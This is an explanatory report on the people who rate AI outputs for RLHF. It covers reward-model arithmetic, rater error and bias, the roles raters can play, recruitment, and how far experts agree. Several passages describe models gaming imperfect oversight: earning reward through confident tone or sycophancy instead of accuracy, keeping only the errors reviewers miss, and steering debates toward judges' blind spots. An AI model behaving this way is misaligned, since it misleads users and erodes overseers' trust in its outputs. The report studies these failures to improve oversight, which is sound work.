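# The judgment and character of the people who rate AI outputs

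## What raters do and how their judgments shape a model

A large language model is a program that generates text, and developers build one in two stages. In pre-training, they train it on an enormous body of writing, after which it can continue almost any passage, including false and harmful ones. In post-training, they turn it into a usable assistant. Much of post-training relies on human opinion. Developers show people the model's outputs, ask which are better, and adjust the model toward what those people preferred, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Companies call these people annotators, labelers, evaluators or raters.

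Raters mostly read a request and two answers to it, then pick the better answer. Developers call the resulting records preference data. Some raters score one answer at a time, for example from 1 to 5, or label outputs as harmful or harmless. Others write answers themselves, as demonstrations for the model to imitate. Raters also grade finished models in evaluations, and some try to provoke bad behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as the work of the company's crowd workers. Ordinary users also rate outputs when they press a thumbs-up button or pick between two answers a chatbot shows side by side.

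### One comparison, from the screen to the model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why their bread did not rise. Answer A lists old yeast and a cold kitchen as likely causes and includes a way to test the yeast. Answer B is a flat statement that cold water killed the yeast. B is wrong, since hot water kills yeast and cold water only slows it down, but it is shorter and sounds more certain.

The interface determines how a rater can judge a pair of replies. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's online textbook on RLHF, describes an early Anthropic interface in which the rater held a conversation with the model, chose between two replies, and could add notes or rate the whole conversation. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle. The eight-point scale that Anthropic used has no midpoint, so the rater must favor one reply. Developers then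 usually keep only which reply the rater preferred, so a slight preference for A is recorded the same way as a strong one.

That record is also purely relative. Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative on the screen, so both may be wrong. Comparing answers is attractive because it is far easier than writing a good one, so a rater can help train a model that writes better than the rater does.

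*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) sets out what happens next. If several raters judged the same outputs, the developer combines their verdicts. The developer trains a reward model on the results, and then uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A reward model is a second network that takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, a prediction of how highly raters would judge that answer. The link between comparisons and numbers is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. In words, the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give even odds, and the odds lengthen as the gap grows. In symbols, with x for the request and r for the score:

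P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

Inverting the formula gives the gap in reward as the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the share of raters who prefer A. If 80% of raters prefer the first bread answer, the gap is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39.

Training reaches that figure by adjusting the gap with each vote. A vote for A widens the gap in proportion to the probability the reward model still gives B, and a vote for B narrows it in proportion to the probability given to A. At a gap of 1.39, the reward model predicts 80% for A, so a vote for B moves the gap four times as far as a vote for A (0.8 versus 0.2). If there are four votes for A to every one for B, these changes cancel out and the gap stays at 1.39.

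After that, the rater is no longer involved. During reinforcement learning, the language model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and training shifts the language model toward answers that scored well. A rater's judgment about bread therefore slightly influences answers about plumbing that no rater will read. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the rated pairs, but they depend on raters just as much.

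Lambert reports that ratings work best when they concern outputs from the current family of models, so developers buy them in rounds. A typical contract with a data vendor might run for six weeks, with a batch delivered each week, and developers expect to discard more of the early batches than of the late ones.

The single number is the weakest part of this process. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert says it reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, but also the rater's culture and the layout of the interface. A 1947 theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern justifies representing preferences by one number if they obey certain axioms of consistency. The formula produces a score whether or not the axioms hold, and Lambert argues that essentially none of them do for raters, whose preferences drift while they work and change with the framing of the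 question.

### Random error and shared error

Raters make mistakes, and how much that matters depends on whether they make the same ones.

In the bread example, if 80% of careful raters prefer A but 30% of all ratings are coin flips from people who were tired or had stopped reading, the recorded share for A is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 71%. The inferred reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.90. This random error weakens the signal, so the developer needs about twice as many comparisons to establish the preference with the same confidence, but the reward model still ranks A above B. A developer who knows the rate of coin flips can recover the 80% by subtracting the 15 percentage points that the coin flips contributed and dividing the result by 0.7.

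Random rating errors don't change which answer wins on average, but they shrink the margin it wins by. This skews training unless the errors are spread evenly across kinds of answers. If raters skim mostly on long technical answers, the margins shrink most there, and training then puts less weight on getting those answers right.

Now suppose that every rater is careful, but most like confident prose and few know much about yeast. If 65% pick B, the reward gap becomes 0.62 in favor of the wrong answer. A hundred ratings would estimate that 65% to within about 9 percentage points, and ten thousand to within 1, but the extra ratings only measure more precisely how much raters like confidence. A reward model fitted to thousands of pairs like this one comes to reward confidence itself. Reinforcement learning can then raise scores on nearly every request by making the tone more certain, which is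 easier than producing a better answer. Checking whether raters agree won't reveal this shared error, because people with the same taste agree.

The confident-prose example is invented, but people do have this preference. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites evidence that users prefer fluent, agreeable and confidence-inducing outputs even when these make them less skeptical and more inclined to rely too much on the system. Lambert's list of common biases includes length, formatting, the opening words of an answer (which sway the verdict more than they should) and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. He considers length and formatting easier to deal with, because developers can detect them and correct for them in training. Sycophancy is harder because it reflects something in the raters themselves and often lies outside the criteria a developer would think to write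 down.

### In what sense raters are a bottleneck

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, calls the problem "systematic human error". Its *Cognitive Science* research agenda lists causes ranging from idiosyncratic prior beliefs and limited attention to reasoning flaws and moral blind spots. The agenda explicitly assumes that each output has a quality that someone could in theory establish, even if nobody can see it straight away. It also assumes that the model is trained on the raters' preferences even though it knows more about the task than the raters and any AI assistants helping them. UK AISI gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading the code whether it will run.

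Raters' judgment is a bottleneck because it limits what other improvements to training can achieve. If a developer adds computing power, collects more comparisons or improves the training algorithm, the model will get better at earning approval. But once raters can't tell better outputs from worse ones, training no longer pushes the model to get better at the task. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues), another UK AISI publication, lists five bottlenecks in human supervision: limited attention and throughput, biased judgment, contested values, weak counterfactual reasoning and the limits of raters' expertise. Hiring more raters can make up for a shortage of hours, but it doesn't correct mistakes that the new raters also make.

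*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a UK AISI post, explains that an oversight procedure may be safe if people make only random errors and still be unsafe with the errors people actually make. The post is about debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. It considers a weaker assumption, that judges are wrong on at most some small fraction of questions. But a judge might be wrong on 1% of the questions people normally ask, while training steers the debaters toward strange questions that fall mostly within that 1%. A reader asked how anyone could measure the fraction without correct answers to compare with. One reply was to give some questions larger teams, more expertise and more time, and see how often the result agrees with the ordinary judgment. That works only where the extra effort leads to the truth, which it doesn't if the experts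 share the judges' blind spots.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes the same pressure in AI systems that carry out safety research. Optimization removes the mistakes reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. A low error rate measured before training can therefore be a poor guide to the error rate afterwards.

A model can be better than its individual raters. Suppose each rater independently picks the better of two answers 71% of the time. The majority verdict of three such raters is right 80% of the time, and that of eleven is right 93% of the time. A reward model gets a similar benefit even if each pair is rated only once, because it fits one scoring rule to many thousands of comparisons, and random errors don't follow a consistent pattern.

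A model may also generalize beyond its supervisor's abilities. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes work by Burns and colleagues (2023) in which a weak supervisor directly trains a more capable AI. The hope is that the stronger model already partly understands the task and can therefore learn what the supervisor meant from flawed labels. UK AISI calls this weak-to-strong alignment and treats representative democracy as a special case of it.

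This reply works well against random error, as the arithmetic alone nearly proves, but it is much weaker against errors that raters share. A consistent preference for confident prose is as regular a pattern as a preference for accuracy, and where the two coincide in the data, the comparisons don't show which one the raters meant to reward. The model might still generalize toward accuracy, but a developer who cannot check the answers independently cannot know whether it did.

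### Where human ratings still matter in 2026

Raters did a larger share of the work a few years ago. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) starts from InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose three training steps became the standard: human demonstrations, a reward model trained on human comparisons, and reinforcement learning against that reward model. By late 2024, open recipes had added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program instead of a rater checks the output, such as whether a mathematics answer is correct or a reply is in lowercase as instructed. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek made this kind of training central to its R1 model. Several developers now train a set of specialist models and then teach a single general model to imitate them.

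Raters are left with the work that no program can check. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, notes that models trained heavily on verifiable rewards still use large amounts of RLHF. Elsewhere in the RLHF Book, he says preference training handles the style of a model's language and the subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. NVIDIA's June 2026 technical report on Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model, describes the same split between automatic checks and judgment. Hidden tests reward the model's software repairs automatically. A reward model picks the best of several candidate replies for the chat examples used in fine-tuning. Office work, such as a spreadsheet or a report, has to be "qualitatively acceptable to a human evaluator or proxy judge".

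A developer can also do RLHF without hiring raters. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, keeps an RLHF stage for open-ended quality but takes its rewards from a publicly available reward model. Its developers tried requests from HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset with more varied tasks, but found that the reward model could not score the answers reliably. Reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. They settled on requests from an older dataset and added a length penalty. A team that works this way inherits the reward model's judgments and blind spots, and has no raters of its own to consult about them.

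Large companies still use preference data, according to the training summaries they publish in the European Union. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) includes human-preference data in the post-training of the Gemini 3 Pro family. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data for both text and images, used during reinforcement learning, and notes that chats may enter training when users send feedback through the thumbs buttons. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) does not mention preference ratings by name, but it describes data that OpenAI and its vendors create, some of it with experienced professionals who reproduce real office work. People also contribute to safety testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), some of the difficult requests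 used to test the model come from people hired or invited to attack it.

None of these companies gives quantities. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* treats the move toward AI feedback as an economic shift already under way. The public evidence supports the claim that frontier developers still use human ratings, but it isn't enough to estimate the share of human ratings in their preference data.

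Evaluation is the clearest case of growing demand. According to Lambert, Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of two models, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million within roughly eight months of starting to sell such comparisons to businesses. People also check the AI judges that now do much of the scoring. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) used both four AI judges and human raters to compare a newly trained model with its predecessor. By majority verdict, the AI judges gave the new model 63.3% wins, 13.3% losses and 23.3% ties. The human raters also preferred the new model, but their majority verdicts were 50.7% wins, 8.7% losses and about 41% ties. Either the people missed improvements that the AI judges picked up, or the AI judges saw differences that do not matter to people. Because the raters were non-experts and the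 comparison was small, the paper treats it as a diagnostic check, and it cannot settle which explanation is right.

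## Deciding whether raters speak for the developer, the facts or the public

Whether the human raters or the AI judges were right about that newly trained model depends on what the raters were meant to do. A developer has to decide this before hiring raters, because a person who represents ordinary users well can be bad at spotting better reasoning.

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the developer's judgment to cases its staff have no time to look at. They can supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can hold some authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave.

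The three roles differ in how the developer should respond when it disagrees with a rater. If the rater speaks for the developer, the developer is free to overrule the rating, which was only a guess at what the developer would say. If the rating is evidence about the facts, the developer would be irrational to ignore it, though better evidence can outweigh it. If the rater has authority to decide on the public's behalf, the developer has reason to follow the verdict even while thinking it wrong, much as the losing side accepts a vote.

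### One answer about a diet

Suppose a user wants to lose a lot of weight before a wedding next month. The chatbot offers a plan of 700 calories a day, with a closing line about seeing a doctor. Is that answer harmful? Coyne's scheme gives a different rating operation for each role:

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the ratings | How to combine the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
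| Extension | People who tend to judge as the developer's staff do | "Does this answer break our policy on health advice?" | Compare them with answers the staff have already given | Majority |
| Evidence about a fact | Dietitians and doctors | "Given what you know, is this plan likely to injure a healthy adult?" | See whether the experts agree with one another | Majority |
| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or people with a good sense of what others think | "Would most people find this answer irresponsible?" | Neither of those checks | Keep the percentage |
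| Authority | A random, representative sample of the public | "Should the system be able to give this answer?" | Neither of those checks | A voting rule that needs its own moral defense |

Suppose 60 of 100 raters call an answer harmful. If the raters are acting as an extension of the developer, the answer is harmful and the other 40 got it wrong, so the developer might retrain them or dismiss those who make the most errors. If the raters are dietitians judging a factual question, the majority is probably right unless they share the same mistake. If the aim was to measure opinion, the finding is that 60% consider the answer harmful, and recording only "harmful" discards most of the information the developer paid for. If the raters have the authority to decide, the majority may well prevail, but the other 40 made no error, and dropping them for dissenting would be tampering with the vote.

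A developer can still run some checks where the entry is "neither". It can draw a second sample and see whether the split is about the same. It can also catch raters who aren't reading by asking questions that don't depend on values, such as whether the response mentions a doctor.

### Two recruitment policies from 2022

Two early projects published unusually full accounts of how they found their raters, and they made opposite choices.

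*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors from the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI who worked on InstructGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the rough cutoff on each task was 75% agreement with the researchers. They also wrote replies to delicate requests, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, with a rough cutoff of 6. Finally, they named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech.

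Raters here were recruited mostly to extend the developer's judgment. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, since they wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about edge cases. They add that OpenAI's customers also shaped the result by supplying most of the requests used in the comparisons, and that those customers came largely from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees.

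It isn't clear that the screening did much. The researchers also hired raters from the same vendors without a screening test. These raters agreed with one another 77% of the time, against 73% for the screened team. They preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened team, so the preference wasn't limited to people who had helped train the model. But two groups from the same vendors are weak evidence about the wider public. Only 19 raters answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Three quarters of them were under 35, and Filipinos and Bangladeshis each outnumbered Americans.

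In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic's researchers largely let workers use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They recruited most of the workers from well-qualified US workers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and did not filter anyone on agreement. They guessed that people who write well also judge well, so they read the conversations of their most prolific workers and kept working with those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. When the researchers later compared their own choices with the workers', they matched only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

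Agreement of 63% with the researchers is a poor result for extension. It isn't necessarily poor for evidence, where raters don't have to match the researchers' opinion, and Coyne places this project under evidence. Bai and colleagues hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be as useful as a smaller dataset that they checked more carefully. But when the researchers made their selection, roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data, which is a small crowd and far too few people for a survey of opinion. The workers also often preferred answers containing broken web links, a mistake that differences in values don't explain and that they could have caught by clicking the links.

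### What developers disclose now

The public record on current raters is much thinner. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they reveal. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though the criteria and the set of companies had changed. Training data is among the subjects companies reveal least about. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), only one developer that acknowledged using outside data workers published their wages.

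Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic scores of zero for disclosing its main sources of new human data, its instructions to workers, and workers' pay and location, although it credits the company with publishing significant detail on labor protections. Anthropic replied that it uses internal teams and various outside vendors, and that the rest is proprietary. The scorers refused to count the instructions in Anthropic's older research papers because it is unclear whether the company still uses them. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists OpenAI's instructions to data workers as "Not disclosed".

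Little had changed by September 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes its crowd workers in almost the same words as the card for Claude 4 the year before, without giving their number or explaining how the platforms choose them. The card does mention that post-training aims at the values in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how the model should behave. That suggests a move toward extension and away from letting workers define harm for themselves. But the company hasn't published what it tells raters to do with the document, so outsiders can't tell whether a current model's standard for harm came from a policy team, specialists or whoever was available on a platform.

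### Whether raters can have authority

Authority is the hardest of the three roles to accept that raters have, because the developer writes the question, pays for the answer and can replace anyone who gives it. Coyne accepts that a single rater has no authority over anybody, but he claims that a group can have it if the raters are a random or representative selection of the public and the developer consents to their deciding. He responds to the objection that raters answer to the developer by saying that governments sometimes create independent agencies, even ones that supervise the government itself, and then don't interfere with them.

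That reply shows that the arrangement is possible. But agencies are usually independent because laws make it hard to dismiss their leaders or ignore their decisions, and raters have no comparable protection. A developer that dislikes a result can reword the question, recruit new raters or leave the data out of training, all without telling anyone outside the company. Raters are therefore only advisers unless the developer publicly commits in advance to following their result.

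Another problem is that raters usually judge whether an output is harmful or helpful, which sounds like reporting a belief. Coyne answers that some cases are so open-ended that answering means making a decision. He is probably right about those cases, but people who believe they are giving an opinion have not knowingly agreed to make rules for anyone. Even his own examples fall short of his conditions. One is jury learning, a method from Gordon and colleagues (2022) that predicts how each person in a dataset would vote. It addresses whose votes count, but the practitioner still chooses which groups sit on the jury and in what proportion.

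OpenAI has tried asking the public more directly. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes its survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four candidate answers to each of 5 to 20 requests on which people might reasonably differ, and explained the rankings. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

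Some of the 80% agreement may come from the ranking model's earlier training rather than from the Model Spec. OpenAI notes that the model had previously trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules.

OpenAI decided which of the public's preferences to adopt. A researcher and an automated procedure each drafted changes to the Model Spec based on the disagreements, and an internal review adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. Participants supported tailored political content and erotica for adults, but OpenAI adopted neither. It had an argument for caution, at least on politics, because a person ranking four answers to a single request doesn't see the effects of a system sending persuasive messages to millions.

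In Coyne's terms, this was evidence about opinion, from a sample that left out anyone who couldn't read English. OpenAI concedes that it never took the final proposals back to participants, and that a process with so many automated parts may not be legitimate enough. It had already run pilot studies of a similar size, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the feedback mechanisms OpenAI is still investing in.

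Ratings may be the wrong place to look for public authority. Coyne also discusses Collective Constitutional AI, a method from Huang and colleagues (2024) in which an outside group, chosen to be representative, picks written principles and an AI system applies them. A group can debate a principle and its implications, and outsiders can check whether the developer used it, neither of which is possible with a rater's click on one answer.

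### Mixing the roles, and splitting the task

Suppose the developer never makes this decision and just asks a mixed group of raters whether the diet answer is harmful. A third of them apply what they take to be company policy, and 95% of those say yes. Another third think about medical danger, and 80% say yes. The rest go by what people around them would think, and 35% say yes. The overall figure is 70%, which is too low as a measure of either policy or medical danger and twice the level of public concern.

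Coyne calls this fragmentation and suspects that it partly explains why raters in RLHF projects so often disagree. His example is the instruction given to InstructGPT's raters to ensure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, which doesn't specify whose standard to use. The example is a little unfair, because the raters also received a page of definitions and rules for trade-offs. But for borderline cases, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. The choice then depended on the rater's own taste, and OpenAI had picked its main team of raters partly because they shared the researchers' taste.

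In other pipelines one step undoes another. A developer might recruit a representative sample to learn a community's standards, then drop everyone who disagrees with its staff and end up with the staff's view at greater expense. Coyne thinks Anthropic's 2022 project did a mild version of this by discussing hard cases with workers in a chat channel, but the example is doubtful because Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to check that pay was fair and to hear about problems. Coyne's more serious worry is that if a company announces that experts or the public decided, while its own staff kept control, responsibility for any harm appears to pass to people who could not have prevented it.

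The same raters can sometimes serve two of these purposes. If the developer only wants its health advice to be correct, raters who know what is correct also extend its judgment, so it should hire dietitians. Raters can also provide both evidence and authority, as a jury does. Its verdict carries weight both because jurors tend to get it right and because they were drawn at random. But raters can't both extend the developer's judgment and have the authority to speak for the public, because choosing them for their agreement with the staff removes the independence that authority requires.

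Coyne's recommendation is to split a rating task into parts and choose a role for each, according to what would settle the question. For the diet answer:

- Whether 700 calories a day is dangerous doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so dietitians should supply evidence.
- Whether the wording is insulting to heavier people depends on what a community finds offensive, so the developer should survey that community.
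- Whether the tone should be brisk or warm is the developer's business, because it is the developer's product.
- Whether an adult who understands the risk should get the plan anyway is something on which reasonable people go on disagreeing. The developer can decide and take responsibility, or hand the decision to a representative group.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues first asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because answering it required too much speculation about how someone would use the output. They switched to narrower questions, such as whether the output denigrated a protected group or contained violent content.

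Splitting helps less with political controversy, which Coyne assigns to authority. He includes whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer, though he accepts that the election has a factual winner. A representative majority could then vote for silence about a true result. Coyne says raters' discretion can be limited, and it seems sensible to limit it here.

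The other difficulty is that each part needs its own raters, instructions and checks, which adds cost, and the parts must then be combined because reinforcement learning still typically needs a single score. Coyne doesn't say how to weight them, but he points out that any single reward already contains some weighting, and that choosing the weights is itself a question for the developer, for evidence or for the public. For example, a developer that counts medical danger twice as heavily as helpfulness has made that choice itself rather than taking it from a dietitian.

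## Choosing raters for expert knowledge

A developer that asks dietitians whether 700 calories a day is dangerous is paying for knowledge its ordinary raters lack. This makes sense if the answer doesn't depend on who gives it and someone with training can work it out from what is on the screen.

Much of programming, medicine and law meets both conditions. A programmer can run a function on an empty list and watch it crash. A pharmacist will notice that two drugs in a treatment plan interact, and a lawyer may remember that a higher court overruled the case a chatbot is citing. Lay raters see a fluent paragraph whether or not it contains such errors. Some factual checks, such as clicking a link to see whether it works, need no training.

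On other questions, training mainly gives people better-developed reasons for disagreeing. Three psychotherapists may disagree about how firmly a chatbot should push a reluctant user toward treatment, and nothing on the screen shows which of them is right. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Gordon and colleagues in which expert labels often failed to settle disagreements among crowd workers and added new disagreements among the experts.

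### Testing what raters know

The easiest way to screen raters for expertise is to check their credentials. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that the reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions for comparing AI models, all had a graduate degree in their field. A degree shows that someone once learned a subject, but not that they have kept up with it or that they can find mistakes in someone else's work, which is most of what a rater does.

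OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an evaluation of AI models on office work from 44 occupations, required experts to have at least four years in their occupation and a record of promotion and management. Candidates then had to pass a video interview and a background check, complete training and pass a quiz. The average expert had 14 years of experience, and OpenAI selected fewer than one applicant in ten to contribute tasks. Filters like these keep out impostors, but a record of promotion is an imperfect sign of accuracy because employers promote people for many other reasons.

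Work samples are a closer test of the skill a developer wants. The GDPval researchers at first read every task themselves and promoted the people who consistently wrote good ones to reviewers. The best reviewers then trained as lead reviewers and promoted others. Anthropic had used a similar method in 2022, when it kept the crowd workers who wrote well. But writing a good legal memo and noticing what is wrong with someone else's are different skills. The method also needs staff who can recognize good work in the field, and their tastes are passed on as the people they promote go on to promote others.

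In a trial task, the candidate rates real outputs and the staff compare the ratings with their own. The InstructGPT project used a test like this, with a cutoff of 75% agreement. The method suits raters who are meant to extend the staff's judgment, but it can penalize experts for knowing more than the staff, as when a cardiologist's rating differs from an engineer's because the engineer misunderstands beta blockers.

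The most direct way to test a candidate's expert knowledge is to have them rate outputs already known to be right or wrong. The developer should count the wrong outputs a candidate accepts separately from the sound ones they reject, because a candidate who accepts everything scores 90% on a test in which only a tenth of the outputs are wrong. The test also needs someone who can write a correct answer key. This is easiest for settled questions, so the test reveals less about how a candidate judges borderline cases, where the developer needs the most help.

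### When the answer key is wrong

Humanity's Last Exam drew on more expertise than almost any rating operation. Nearly 1,000 contributors from over 500 institutions wrote the questions, and each of the best 50 questions won a $5,000 prize. Experts then reviewed the submissions in two rounds. But the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

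FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, concluded that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions had answers that were wrong or misleading according to the published literature. The exam's organizers later put the figure at 18% for a health-focused subset. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions, 16 of which had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers.

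The way the organizers selected questions probably made this worse. They accepted a question for review only if leading AI models failed to give the contributor's answer, and a model nearly always "fails" a question whose official answer is wrong. Suppose 5% of 1,000 submissions have wrong answers, and the models solve 80% of the sound ones. Then 190 sound questions pass this filter along with all 50 faulty ones, and the share with wrong answers rises from 5% to 21% before review begins. A developer that collects "hard cases" by looking for disagreement between its model and its experts will have the same problem.

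The largest audit of Humanity's Last Exam is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba. Outside specialists checked all 2,500 questions, the researchers compared the official answers with repeated attempts by AI models, and their own experts made the final decisions. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The revisions include repairs to notation and to the accompanying explanations, so these figures don't mean that three quarters of the answers were wrong. Among the questions that did not pass at first, the reviewers judged about 37% of the mathematics answers and 38% of the biology and medicine answers to be wrong. In engineering and the humanities, they mostly couldn't tell whether the answers were wrong.

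The corrections changed the models' scores considerably. GPT-5.2 rose from 33% to 43% on the whole exam, and from 14% to 52% on the questions whose wording or answer Zhai and colleagues had revised. Part of that gain may be circular, since the reviewers could see the models' answers when they decided what was correct.

One correction by Zhai and colleagues also shows that experts can dispute a technical answer. The question was about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. It concerned how often the target accepts when both are the same model. The contributor answered slightly less than always, because graphics chips round numbers differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to always, which is correct in theory. An engineer who has seen the real system reject a word might agree with the contributor.

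A faulty answer key leads a developer to reject qualified candidates. If the key to a yes-or-no test is wrong on 16% of the questions, a candidate who makes no mistakes scores 84% and fails a cutoff of 90%, while someone who shares the test writer's misconceptions passes. The developer can limit the damage by asking candidates to explain the answers that were marked wrong and having a second expert read the explanations.

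### How often professionals agree

OpenAI's HealthBench grades medical answers against checklists that doctors wrote. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar Chinese benchmark, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. Almost every case had two graders, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. This level of agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the doctors marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people who did so at random would disagree on only about 35% of cases.

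Dropping unusually harsh or lenient doctors would have barely reduced disagreement here. Differences between doctors explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points.

Missing information mattered more. Doctors disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation left out context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. When the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed on only 13.4%, perhaps because doctors can agree that an answer should admit the uncertainty. Supplying the missing context is therefore worth trying before paying for more senior doctors, but it won't bring disagreement close to zero, because missing or ambiguous information explained only about 3% of the variation.

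Some of the remaining disagreement may come from doctors disagreeing with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of pathologists who looked at the same breast biopsies twice. When the cells were abnormal but not clearly cancerous, they repeated their first diagnosis only 53% of the time. HealthBench can't show how large this effect is, since no doctor graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas also found no sign in HealthBench that specialists do better in their own field, but the test was weak because they had to infer each doctor's specialty from the cases that doctor graded.

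GDPval covers a wider range of professions. Its graders compared unlabeled pieces of work from their own occupation, some by a human professional and some by AI models. Each comparison took over an hour. Two graders agreed 70.8% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one saw a tie and the other had a preference. They agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's, so the figure for closely matched work is lower.

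The contractors who rated ordinary chatbot answers for InstructGPT agreed with each other 73% to 77% of the time. The professionals who rated work for GDPval agreed less often, but GDPval's tasks were much harder. Agreement is therefore a poor measure of expertise, and the lower rate doesn't mean the professionals were worse judges.

The experts also spent part of that expensive hour on things anyone could judge. GPT-5 lost comparisons mainly because of formatting errors, and before the researchers improved its instructions, more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. A developer could have a lay rater reject those files first and keep the lawyers and accountants for judging the content.

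### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

Jafari and colleagues chose mental health, where mistakes are dangerous and right answers are hard to establish. They wrote messages from imaginary people, varying how severe each person's problem was and how openly the person described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 of the messages, for 360 responses in all.

Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through a shared rubric, practicing on examples and discussing where they disagreed. Each then scored all 360 responses alone, from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written each one. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses rather than from the raters or from chance. Values below 0.40 conventionally count as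 poor.

| Factor | ICC for one rater | ICC for the average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries (clarity about the AI's limits) | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

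Suicide and self-harm were among the topics the psychiatrists disagreed on most, with scores deviating by an average of 0.598 and 0.566 points respectively. The average deviation was slightly higher for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations (0.602) and lowest for ADHD (0.461). The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically detectable but small, at about 0.14 points.

Some of the disagreement was systematic. Psychiatrist A scored higher than psychiatrist C in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%. On boundaries, C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4.

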